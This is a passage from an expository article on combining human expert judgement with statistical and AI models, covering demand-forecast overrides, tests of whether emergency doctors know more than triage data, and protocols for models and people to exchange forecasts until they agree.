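At a correlation of 0.8, the planner's forecast gets a negative weight. If the model forecasts 1,000 bottles and the planner forecasts 1,100, the best combined forecast is about 976, which is below both. The planner tends to make the same errors as the model, only larger. When the model is 100 bottles too high, the planner is on average 120 too high, so a planner's forecast above the model's is a sign that the model is already too high. In this example, the planner's weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds σm/σp, which is 0.67.

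A negative weight would do harm in a week when the planner knows about a special event. If a company learned the weights in the last row from ordinary weeks and applied them to the shampoo, the planner's forecast of 1,450 would lower the combined forecast to about 894, just as the display was about to raise sales. The errors are related differently in such weeks because the planner's forecast accounts for the display and the model's does not. Using one set of weights for every week therefore causes the same problem as the constant weights people used in the experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues. Integrative judgement learning and human-guided learning avoid this problem because the planner's input is zero in an ordinary week.

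The best-known argument for equal weights comes from Blattberg and Hoch's 1990 paper *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager*. In each of five business forecasting situations, a combination of model and manager did better than either alone. On average, its R² (the share of variation in outcomes explained) was 0.09 higher than that of the better of the two.

According to Feddersen, the managers and models in that study were about equally accurate, and the managers' forecasts explained 25% of the variation that the models had missed. When two forecasts are equally accurate, the formula gives each a weight of one half for any correlation between their errors below 1. Equal weights were therefore a good choice for those companies, but they are a poor choice when the planner is much less accurate than the model. In the example with errors of 100 and 150, equal weights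 beat the model alone only if the correlation is below 0.25.

Half and half is still useful for a company without enough past data to estimate the weights, because weights estimated from a few cases can be badly wrong. But the planner should make her forecast without seeing the model's. If she has already raised the model's forecast from 1,000 to 1,400 because of the display, averaging the two just cuts her change in half.

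### When planners' changes help

In most field studies, planners make the final change themselves. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers (of medicines, food and household products). An earlier version of the paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), reports that planners and other staff agreed the final forecasts in meetings, and that the forecasters said senior managers did not change them afterwards. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of the model's forecasts.

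Reducing a forecast helped much more than raising it. When the manufacturers' staff reduced forecasts, the average percentage error fell from 46.9% to 26.6%. When they raised forecasts, the average error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, although the median error fell slightly, so a minority of very bad changes caused much of the increase. Across all the changed forecasts, the average error fell by 3.6 percentage points. The same figures imply that it would have fallen by about 9 points if staff had made only the downward changes.

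About a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, meaning sales turned out lower than the model had forecast. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing often encourage. They also found that large changes helped more than small ones, probably because people make a large change only when they have a good reason. Planners seemed to make many of the small changes mainly to show that they had looked at the forecast. Weak information can also be hard to ignore. In an experiment that Feddersen describes, participants kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time.

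The retailer's upward changes looked even worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating how much stock would be enough to avoid running out, which is higher than expected sales. A company that treats such a number as a forecast will underestimate what its planners know. The retailer's model was also less accurate than simply repeating the previous week's sales, so some changes may have been attempts to correct it.

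Two studies looked at stocking decisions at car-parts retailers. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (2020) examined how letting merchants override a data-driven tool affected profit. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) concludes that companies should collect what their buyers know and let an algorithm combine it with the data. For instance, buyers could keep the final say on which products the company sells, and the algorithm would use their choices to decide how much stock each shop gets.

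Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe the other study in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, published in FM magazine. A model recommended which parts each shop should stock, and managers made the final decision. In one product category, they overrode 48% of the recommendations. In 38% of all decisions, they overrode the model when they probably should have accepted its recommendation. Their overrides did improve decisions about new products and products with volatile demand, for which past sales are a poor guide.

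Pressure from shop owners made the managers' decisions worse. Some shops belonged to the company, and others had independent owners who were careful with cash and suspected that the model was a way to sell them more stock. Managers overrode the model about equally often for both kinds of shop, but only 7% of their overrides for company shops were downward, against 37% for independent shops. The downward overrides often removed parts that would probably have sold. Downward changes had helped the manufacturers in the study by Fildes and colleagues, but at the car-parts retailer many of them reflected what the owners wanted rather than what the managers expected customers to buy.

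Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, varied how much people could intervene in forecasts. They randomly divided 1,888 products, supplied by a large consumer-goods company to a Chinese online retailer, into three groups. For 873 products, the system made the forecast alone. For 746, forecasters could intervene in two of the six steps, changing each region's expected share of demand and the balance between the supplier's own forecast and the retailer's. For the other 269, they could intervene in all six steps, including the final review, so they had the final say.

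The table shows the average error in the final week of the 50-week experiment, as a percentage of actual demand. New products had been on sale for less than six months.

| Forecast | System alone | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
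| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |

More human involvement greatly improved long-range forecasts for established products but greatly worsened both long-range and two-week forecasts for new ones. Two-week forecasts for established products were best when people intervened in only two steps. For new products, the differences between using the system alone and intervening in two steps were small enough to be due to chance. Revilla and colleagues suggest that people can use their experience of how products sell over the years, but see false patterns when a product has little sales history.

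The results for new products seem to conflict with those from the car-parts retailer, where managers' overrides helped. This is possibly because the car-parts managers chose when to override the model, while forecasters in the six-step group had to complete every step for each product they received, whether or not they knew anything special about it. The tasks also differed, since deciding whether to stock a part does not require an exact sales forecast.

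Labelling a forecasting system as AI can also affect how planners adjust its forecasts. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional model with an AI system. The retailer's planners could change the forecasts of both systems. People made larger changes after poor forecasts labelled as AI than after equally poor forecasts from a traditional model, probably because they had expected more from AI. They also made smaller changes as a system became more accurate.

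A larger change after a bad week may therefore reflect a planner's disappointment with the system rather than new information about the product. This matters for integrative judgement learning, which uses the size of planners' changes. If a company switches to a system labelled as AI, its planners may start making larger changes without knowing any more than before, and the weight learned from their old changes will be too high. Human-guided learning ignores the size of the change, but it would still go wrong if disappointed planners began reporting events they would previously have thought too minor to mention.

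## Emergency triage: testing whether doctors know more than the data

The surgeons and planners in the last two cases gave a system their own numbers. Collecting such numbers is only worth the time if people know something the model does not. An organisation with records of past decisions and outcomes can test for this before asking for any numbers. Researchers have developed such tests by studying emergency departments, where doctors decide whether to admit patients who are bleeding from the stomach or bowel.

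The doctors in this case had the final say over every patient. The researchers later used the records to calculate what would have happened if a system had made some or most of the decisions.

### The decision and the score

About 530,000 people a year receive treatment in the United States for acute gastrointestinal bleeding, which is sudden bleeding in the digestive tract. Some need an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, while others can safely go home. The most reliable way to find the cause is to look inside with a camera, but this is invasive and costly, especially at short notice. Emergency doctors therefore have to use other signs to judge how serious the bleeding is.

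Many doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which has nine inputs: pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin, blood urea nitrogen (a waste product in the blood), heart failure, liver disease, fainting, black stools and sex. Each sign of danger adds points, for a total between 0 and 23. Sex affects only how many points a haemoglobin level gets. Under US and international guidelines, someone who scores 0 or 1 can go home and have further tests later.

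The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but an emergency doctor can ask. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) point out in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that even the patient's electronic record may lack this information, for instance if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

### How accurate the doctors were

Alur and colleagues studied 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one health system between 2014 and 2018. They recorded an adverse outcome if a patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. About 42% of patients had an adverse outcome. They treated each admission as a prediction of an adverse outcome, and compared the doctors' decisions with simple rules that admit everyone above a certain score.

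| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the doctors chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted. Specificity is the share of the other patients who went home. The doctors admitted almost every patient who had an adverse outcome, but also about three-quarters of those who did not. The guideline rule, which is to admit patients with a score above 1, was more accurate overall and only slightly less sensitive.

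Some of the doctors' apparently unnecessary admissions may have been justified. The score's designers also wanted to predict who would need a blood transfusion, but a transfusion does not count as an adverse outcome in this study. Admitting a patient only for a transfusion therefore counts as a mistake.

### Comparing patients with identical data

To test whether the doctors had residual information, which these averages do not show, Alur and colleagues compared patients with the same values for all nine inputs. Suppose a doctor admits one of two such patients and sends the other home, and only the admitted patient has an adverse outcome. No formula that uses just those inputs could have told the two apart. The doctor could have been right about a single pair by luck, so the test uses many pairs.

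Let X be the model's data, Ŷ the doctor's decision and Y the outcome. The test starts from the assumption that doctors have no residual information, which in symbols is

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X.

This means that for patients with the same X, the doctor's decision is unrelated to the outcome. If so, exchanging the two decisions within a pair is as likely to correct mistakes as to create them. The test has four steps:

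1. Match patients into pairs with identical data.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to exchange the two decisions, then count the mistakes in the whole set.
3. Repeat the second step many times (1,000 in this study).
4. Calculate how often the shuffled decisions contain as few mistakes as the real ones. If this almost never happens, the doctors probably knew something that was not in the data.

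In 956 of 1,000 identical pairs, swapping the two patients' decisions made no difference because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors had made the right choice for both patients 42 times and the wrong choice for both twice. If they had been guessing, the chance of doing at least this well would have been less than one in ten billion.

Data with many precise measurements contain few identical patients, so the test also allows pairs that are merely similar, which makes it less reliable. If one patient's haemoglobin is slightly lower, a doctor may correctly admit that patient using only the recorded data, and the test will wrongly count this as residual information. Normally, a test at the 5% level wrongly detects residual information at most 5% of the time. Alur and colleagues proved that with L imperfect pairs, this limit rises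 by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the largest amount by which the true chance of an exchange differs from one half. With 1,000 pairs, even an ε of 0.0001 can add nearly 10 percentage points. The result for identical pairs is therefore the most convincing. When the researchers used all 1,808 possible pairs, 265 of them not identical, the count was 66 to 4.

Patients with identical inputs can still differ in ways that the hospital has on record. For example, the score uses only whether the pulse is above a cut-off, so two patients above it have the same input even if one has a much faster pulse. A doctor who notices the faster pulse is using a measurement that a better model could also use. Alur and colleagues found similar results when they defined the inputs in other ways, so this is less likely to explain the whole effect.

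The test shows that doctors know something extra about some patients, but it cannot identify which ones. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups whose members had identical inputs. Most groups had only a handful of people. They also compared patients with the same total Glasgow-Blatchford score. These groups were larger, and the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes at most scores, including those near the guidelines' cut-off. But this second comparison shows only that doctors add something to the score. A better model with the same nine inputs might make their contribution unnecessary.

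### Groups that a model cannot divide

Alur and colleagues looked for something between these two extremes. They first choose a class of models, called F, which contains every model that a hospital might realistically use. They then look for groups of patients within which none of those models can predict who will have an adverse outcome. Such a group is *indistinguishable* for that class. Formally, a group S is α-indistinguishable if every model f in F satisfies

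|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

The covariance is positive if patients with higher forecasts tend to have more adverse outcomes, and zero if there is no such tendency. The number α is a small tolerance.

A *multicalibrated partition* divides all patients into non-overlapping groups S₁, …, S_K, each of which is α-indistinguishable. One group may have a risk of 10% and another a risk of 90%, but no model in the class can usefully separate the patients within either group.

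Multicalibration extends *calibration*, which means that events given a probability p happen a share p of the time. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) gives the example of a hospital risk score: among patients with a score of 0.3, about 30% should have the adverse outcome. A score can be calibrated overall and still be too high for young patients and too low for old ones. Multicalibration requires the score to be calibrated within many groups at once. Correcting it separately for each group does not work when the groups overlap or are too numerous to list.

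For the bleeding patients, Alur and colleagues chose the class of decision trees with at most three yes-or-no questions per patient, about any of the nine inputs or the total score. An algorithm began with a rough forecast of each patient's risk and sorted the patients into bands with similar forecasts. Within each band, it searched for a tree that predicted outcomes better. It used any such tree to improve the forecasts, and repeated the search until no tree helped much. The seven final bands became the groups.

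It is hard to verify that groups found this way fully meet the definition. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that measuring how far a forecast falls short of multicalibration can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated forecast. A hospital can still check directly whether doctors' decisions predict outcomes within each group.

### A separate rule for each group

Once the hospital has the groups, it can learn how much the doctor's judgement is worth in each one:

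1. Sort past patients into the groups.
2. In each group, fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the doctor's decision alone.
3. When a new patient arrives, find the patient's group.
4. Put the doctor's decision into that group's formula to get the forecast.

The doctor's decision is now only an input. If it has been unrelated to outcomes in a group of patients, the formula gives it no weight and forecasts the group's average risk. If doctors admit far too many people in another group but are nearly always right when they send someone home, the formula accounts for that pattern too.

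Alur and colleagues proved that this method improves on every model in the class. If the formula in group k is the straight line γ + βŶ that fits best, then for every f in F

E_k[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4Cov_k(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E_k[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α,

where E_k and Cov_k are the average and the covariance within the group. The method's mean squared error is therefore lower than any model's by at least 4Cov², less a small allowance of 2α for whatever the models can still predict within the group.

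Suppose a group has 100 patients, 40 of whom have an adverse outcome, and α is zero. The best forecast without the doctor is 40% for everyone, and its mean squared error is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The doctor admits 50 of these patients. Of those, 32 have an adverse outcome, compared with 8 of the 50 who go home. The formula therefore forecasts 64% for patients the doctor admits and 16% for the rest.

The covariance is the share of patients who are both admitted and have an adverse outcome, minus the share expected if the two were unrelated: 0.32 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12. The guaranteed gain is 4 × 0.12² = 0.058, which lowers the error from 0.24 to 0.182. If α were 0.01 instead of zero, the guaranteed gain would fall to 0.038.

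The 4 comes from a standard result about regression. Fitting a line reduces the mean squared error by Cov² divided by the variance of the doctor's decision. The variance of a number between 0 and 1 is never more than a quarter, so the reduction is at least 4Cov². In the example, it is exactly 4Cov² because the doctor admits half the patients. When doctors admit nearly everyone, the variance is smaller and the reduction is larger than 4Cov².

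### What the doctors added

Alur and colleagues formed the seven groups using 2,893 patients and tested the method on the other 724. The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, most strongly in the fourth. The doctors admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, so their decisions there could add no information about outcomes.

Across all 724 patients, using the doctors' decisions did not significantly improve the forecasts. The mean squared error was 0.1442 (95% confidence interval 0.1278 to 0.1609) when the forecast was each group's average risk, and 0.1362 (0.1211 to 0.1541) when it also used the doctor's decision. The intervals mostly overlap, but the improvement could still be real. Both forecasts were for the same patients, so comparing the errors patient by patient could detect a smaller difference.

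The researchers then asked what would happen if the hospital used the groups to make decisions. For each group, the system could admit everyone, send everyone home or leave the decision to the doctor. Seven groups give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. The table compares two of them with the doctors. The true positive rate is the same as sensitivity, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without an adverse outcome who are admitted.

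| Policy | Decisions automated | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors decide for everyone | 0% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| System admits the highest-risk group, doctors decide the rest | 7.6% | 99.7% | 77.0% |
| Doctors decide only in the fourth group | 86% | 97.4% | 53.6% |

The second policy changes no decisions, because the doctors already admitted everyone in the highest-risk group, but it could save time and ensure that nobody overlooks such a patient. The third policy, a form of selective automation, would avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions for every 1,000 patients like these, but it would send home about 10 more patients who go on to have an adverse outcome. According to Alur and colleagues, US and international guidelines require an automated rule to have a sensitivity of at least 99%, so a hospital should not adopt this policy as it stands.

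The estimates are also rough. Only about 300 of the 724 test patients had an adverse outcome, and the third policy missed 2.6% of them, or about eight people. The researchers also compared all the policies on these same patients, so the policies that stand out look somewhat better than they would on new patients.

Most of the fall in unnecessary admissions probably does not come from the doctors' extra knowledge. Admitting everyone with a score above 2, with no doctor involved, had a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 57% among all 3,617 patients, which is close to the third policy's result. The hospital could get much of the benefit just by accepting a slightly higher risk of missing someone.

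### Knowledge that does not change the decision

The doctors' decisions could predict outcomes within groups without significantly lowering the overall error, partly because the doctors admitted 86% of patients, and a decision that is the same for nearly everyone cannot change many forecasts. Mean squared error is also a poor measure of what a doctor's knowledge is worth to the hospital. We can see why by comparing two doctors on the same group of 100 patients: Doctor A, from the earlier example, and Doctor B, who is more cautious.

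| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients admitted | 50 | 90 |
| Risk among those admitted | 64% | 44% |
| Risk among those sent home | 16% | 0% |
| Reduction in mean squared error | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| Benefit if the hospital admits patients with a risk above 50% | 14 fewer mistakes | None |
| Benefit if the hospital admits patients with a risk above 10% | None | 10 fewer unnecessary admissions |

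Doctor A improves the forecasts three times as much as Doctor B, but Doctor B is more useful to a hospital that considers a missed adverse outcome nine times as bad as an unnecessary admission. That hospital should admit anyone with a risk above 10%. It would admit all 100 patients with or without Doctor A's opinion, whereas Doctor B can identify ten who are safe to send home. The real emergency doctors resembled Doctor B more than Doctor A.

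Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) make this point about the tests by Alur and colleagues in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They define *boundary regret* as the loss from sticking with the model's decision after learning what the person knows. It is zero unless the new information moves the forecast across the threshold at which a different decision becomes better. They give a computer-checked proof that the value of consulting someone equals the average boundary regret over everything that person might report. For example, with a threshold of 50%, Doctor A recommends admission for half the patients, and changing the model's decision for them cuts the chance of a mistake from 64% to 36%, a gain of 28 percentage points. Nothing changes for the other half, so the average gain is 14 points, which is the 14 fewer mistakes in the table.

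The researchers tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with an image model and five radiologists, each looking for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. Adding the radiologists' readings made the forecasts considerably more accurate. When a missed condition and a false alarm were treated as equally bad, in all 25 combinations the readings that improved the forecast most also tended to be the most valuable for the decision. When a false alarm was treated as five times as bad, the readings had no estimated value for any decision in 18 of the 25. Even among the X-rays where the model and radiologist disagreed most, about 97% of the readings would not have changed the decision.

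The test may overstate how much the radiologists knew. The correct answer for each X-ray was the majority view of the other four radiologists, so a radiologist could appear well informed just by sharing their colleagues' habits.

### Skill or extra information

Like the surgeons, doctors can improve on a model either because they know a fact it lacks, such as that a patient takes blood thinners, or because they use the same data better. In either case, their decisions can predict outcomes within an indistinguishable group. For example, an experienced doctor might recognise a danger that appears only when four signs occur together, which a decision tree with three questions cannot represent.

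If doctors are only using the data better, a hospital that wants to automate the decision could replace their input with a better model. If they know facts that the data lack, the hospital must keep asking them or start recording those facts. Comparing patients with identical data is the better way to detect missing facts, because no model that uses only those data can tell such patients apart. Comparing patients within groups shows more clearly where doctors help, but the result may change whenever the hospital considers a larger class of models.

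In one study of chest X-rays, radiologists corrected some of the models' mistakes through skill alone. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight leading pre-2022 models from a public competition on detecting atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The radiologists were no better than the models on average. But all eight models predicted atelectasis in 148 of the 500 X-rays (29.6%), and the radiologists correctly ruled it out in some of these. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they cannot have used any other facts about the patients.

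In this group, one radiologist recognised 42.9% of the healthy patients, whom the models had all got wrong, but found only 84.0% of those with the condition. These percentages imply that the radiologist corrected 18 false alarms and missed 17 real cases, so replacing the models' answers with the radiologist's would have left the number of mistakes almost unchanged. The effect on patients would depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

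Later studies used newer models and a more independent measure of the truth. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' written reports with five image models, including a vision transformer, a more recent design. The task was to predict whether patients' blood tests showed signs of heart trouble. The researchers estimated how well an ideal decision-maker could do with the report alone, the model's forecast alone, and both together. For all five models, the report and the forecast each added information to the other.

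In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to pick out the findings in a radiologist's report that an image model had missed. They rewarded it only for findings that would improve the decision beyond what the image model's forecast already allowed. These findings significantly increased the accuracy a decision-maker could achieve, even though the image model was a newer one, built on a large model for chest X-rays. Two doctors reviewed the language model's output for six patients and mostly agreed that the findings were relevant, but one noticed that it had missed a patient's history of heart problems.

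Reports like these can reflect both a radiologist's skill in reading the image and extra information, such as the patient's history. They hold much more detail than a decision to admit or discharge. Alur and colleagues showed that their theorem still holds when the human input is free text, as long as a suitable model turns the text into a forecast. A triage system could therefore use a doctor's note that a patient takes blood thinners, even if the doctor admits nearly everyone.

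### When the decision affects the outcome

All these tests require data on what happened to each patient. Many organisations observe outcomes only for some of their decisions, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. A college, for instance, sees the grades of the students it admits but not those that rejected applicants would have earned. Suppose it admits applicants with poor test scores only if they do very well in an interview. If these students then get good grades, a model trained on the college's records may predict grades as if poor test scores did not matter.

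The problem is smaller for the bleeding patients. The hospitals could see whether patients who went home came back within 30 days. A specialist usually decided whether those who stayed needed an urgent procedure, so the emergency doctor who admitted them was not confirming their own prediction.

But the decision to admit can affect what counts as an adverse outcome. Suppose 20% of a group of identical patients have bleeding that a specialist would treat in hospital, and half of those would stop bleeding on their own if sent home. If doctors admitted patients at random, 20% of those admitted would have an adverse outcome, but only 10% of those sent home would come back. In the test, the doctors' decisions would appear to predict outcomes even though they were random. Alur and colleagues argue that admitting patients does not change how ill they are at that moment. However, their measure of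 illness depends partly on treatment that only admitted patients receive, so the result of 42 to 2 may overstate what the doctors knew.

The difficulty is greater when the whole purpose of a decision is to change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, who try to help students do better. The adapted test checks whether an adviser's actions predict students' later results after accounting for the college's administrative data. A positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that advisers use their own knowledge to choose the right action for each student. Suppose an adviser sends some students to a tutor and their grades improve. The adviser may have known which students needed a tutor, or tutoring may help everyone.

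## Exchanging forecasts until model and person agree

A doctor's decision to admit a patient reveals little about how sure she is. She and the model could instead exchange forecasts of the patient's risk. The model gives its forecast, the doctor replies with her own, the model revises its forecast in light of hers, and they continue until the two are close. Neither has to share the underlying facts. This could suit knowledge that is hard to enter in a form. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of how a patient reacts to touch.

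### Aumann's theorem

The idea goes back to a theorem by the game theorist Robert Aumann in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). In it, two people start with the same *prior*, the probabilities they hold before learning anything about the case. Each then learns different facts and updates those probabilities. If their new probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, the two must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

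The theorem does not cover how two people would reach this state. According to the essay *Review We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that ideal reasoners can reach it in a finite number of steps by repeatedly stating their current probabilities and updating them.

A doctor and a model start from different priors, because the model learned from thousands of records and the doctor from her own patients. Neither is an ideal reasoner, since perfect updating can take too much calculation even for a computer. McKelvey and Page (1990), in *Public and Private Information*, tested a similar process on people. Participants acted on private information, saw a public statistic summarising everyone's actions, and acted again. In theory they should have ended up pooling everything they knew, but they pooled only some of it, and less efficiently than predicted.

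### One exchange with numbers

Suppose a hospital has treated 400 patients with stomach pain. The model has each patient's record type, A or B, and the doctor knows whether the patient's abdomen is tender. The table uses invented numbers to show how many patients needed an urgent operation.

| | Tender | Not tender | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | 45 of 150 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
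| Record B | 45 of 50 (90%) | 15 of 150 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| All | 90 of 200 (45%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

A new patient has record B and a tender abdomen. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The model forecasts 30%, as it would for either type of record.
2. The doctor learns nothing from this and forecasts 45%, the rate among tender patients.
3. The doctor gives 45% only when the abdomen is tender, so the model now forecasts 90%, the rate for tender patients with record B.
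4. The doctor can work out from the 90% that the record is of type B, and she agrees.

If the patient had record A, the model would return to 30% in the third step and the doctor would then agree, because tenderness makes no difference for patients with that record. Both exchanges start with 30% and 45%, so no formula that uses only these two numbers, such as their average of 37.5%, can be right for both patients.

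Across all 400 patients, the mean squared error is 0.21 after the first step, 0.1875 after the second and 0.15 after the third, which is the lowest possible for a forecast that uses both facts.

### Calibration instead of perfect reasoning

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces Aumann's assumptions with a condition that a hospital can check against past cases, called *conversation calibration*. Each forecast must be calibrated separately for every value of the forecast just before it. Among patients for whom the model forecast 30% and the doctor then answered 45%, about 45% must need the operation. If pₖ is the forecast in round k and Y is the outcome, the condition is

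E[Y | pₖ = v, pₖ₋₁ = v′] = v

for every pair of values v and v′. In practice, it only has to hold approximately, with the other side's forecasts grouped into narrow bands. It takes account of the last message and ignores the rest of the conversation, which makes it much easier to meet than perfect updating.

Collina, Goel and colleagues proved that a hospital can convert any model into one that approximately meets this condition, whichever doctor it exchanges forecasts with. The converted model starts with the original model's forecast and learns from the outcomes of past cases how to reply. The doctor has to meet the condition on her own.

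If both sides are calibrated, they must eventually agree. Suppose the model forecasts v′ and the doctor answers v. Because she is calibrated, the average outcome in such cases is v, so her mean squared error is lower than the model's by (v − v′)². In the example, this is (0.45 − 0.30)² = 0.0225, which equals the fall from 0.21 to 0.1875. Each round in which the two sides differ by more than ε in more than a share δ of all cases therefore lowers the overall error by at least ε²δ. The error always lies between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(ε²δ) such rounds.

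The two sides might therefore need up to 1,000 rounds to agree within 10 percentage points in 90% of cases, although the exchange above took four. A more serious problem is that the method needs a number of past cases proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion for the same values of ε and δ. A real hospital could not rely on the guarantee, but it could still check how well calibrated its model and doctors are.

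The two sides can exchange recommended actions instead of percentages, which may be easier for doctors. The maximum number of rounds then falls to 1/(εδ), where ε measures how much worse each side considers the other's recommendation. But a recommendation can leave out important information. Suppose the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 50%. For the patient with record B and a tender abdomen, the model's forecast is 30% and the doctor's is 45%. Both recommend sending the patient home, so they agree at once, although 90% of such patients need an operation.

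In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a chain of yes-or-no facts divided between two sides. When the two sides exchanged exact probabilities, each round added one more fact to the forecast until it reflected them all. If they exchanged actions instead, they passed on only the first fact, and with three facts their decision differed from the best one in a quarter of cases.

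### When agreement leaves out what both sides know

Even an exchange of exact probabilities can end too early. Suppose there are two infections, each with its own antibiotic that does not cure the other. The model has a record of which antibiotic the patient received, and the doctor can recognise the infection. If all four combinations are equally common, the model and the doctor each forecast a 50% chance of recovery. Their forecasts agree immediately and are perfectly calibrated, but combining the two facts would show for certain whether the patient will recover.

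*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an abstract version of the antibiotics example and a condition that rules it out. The condition is that whenever a formula using both sides' data can beat a constant forecast, some formula using only one side's data can also beat it, at least slightly. The antibiotics example does not meet this condition because neither fact predicts anything on its own.

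The paper adds a second condition to conversation calibration. Within each group of cases that share the same last two forecasts, the side that forecast last must be at least as accurate as any formula of a chosen type that uses that side's data. If both conditions hold and the exchange is long enough, the final forecasts are about as accurate as the best formula that uses both sides' data.

The conditions can hold for linear formulas, which add up the facts with a fixed weight for each. The final forecast is then guaranteed to be about as good as the best weighted sum of everything the two sides know. This guarantee does not cover patterns in which the meaning of one fact depends on another, such as the match between antibiotic and infection. The exchange about stomach pain picked up such a pattern, but only because tenderness was already informative by itself.

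*Collaborative Prediction* also shows that the back-and-forth is sometimes necessary even when linear formulas describe the data perfectly. In some cases, no way of combining the two sides' first forecasts can match a forecast made from their pooled data.

### Counting the model's forecast twice

The exchange works only if each side can identify what is new in the other's forecast. Suppose 20% of patients have serious bleeding, or odds of 1 to 4. One patient's record contains a warning sign that quadruples the odds, raising the risk to 50%. The model and the doctor both have this record and no other information about the patient.

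The model forecasts 50%. The doctor had also reached 50%, but she treats the model's forecast as a second, independent warning, so she multiplies the odds by four again and answers 80%. Her odds are now 16 times the original odds. If the model made the same mistake, it would treat her answer as new evidence, multiply its own odds by 16 and forecast 94%, even though both forecasts rest on the same warning sign.

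This mistake is called *correlation neglect*. Conversation calibration rules it out, because only half the patients for whom the doctor answers 80% have serious bleeding. A model that learns its replies from past outcomes would therefore return to 50%.

Multiplying the odds is correct when the person and the model use unrelated evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from one of them means a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both raise the chance to 83.1% if their evidence is unrelated.

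Their mathematical model measures overlap by λ, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It expresses the quality of information as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τH that of the person's own clues and τA that of the AI's. A person who treats all the clues as separate has an expected squared error of

1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ₀ + τH + τA.

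The first term is the error she would have without overlap, and the second is the error the overlap adds. The table uses τ₀ = τH = 1 and τA = 0.5, so the AI is less well informed than the person.

| Share of the AI's clues the person already has | Person alone | AI alone | Person who treats all clues as separate | Best possible combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
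| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

With 80% overlap, she does worse with the AI's forecast than without it, although the forecast contains some information she lacks. Amin and colleagues proved that seeing the forecast always helps if the overlap is below one half. Above that, it helps only if τA is greater than (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τH), which is 1.2 in the last row.

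These results assume that the person makes the final decision. If a system makes the decision instead, it can learn from past cases how much weight to give her revised forecast, as in demand planning. The system could also collect her forecast before she sees the model's, but it would then lose anything she might have worked out from seeing the model's forecast.

### Asking forecasters about each other

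Another way to separate shared from private information is to also ask experts to predict each other's forecasts, as Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*.

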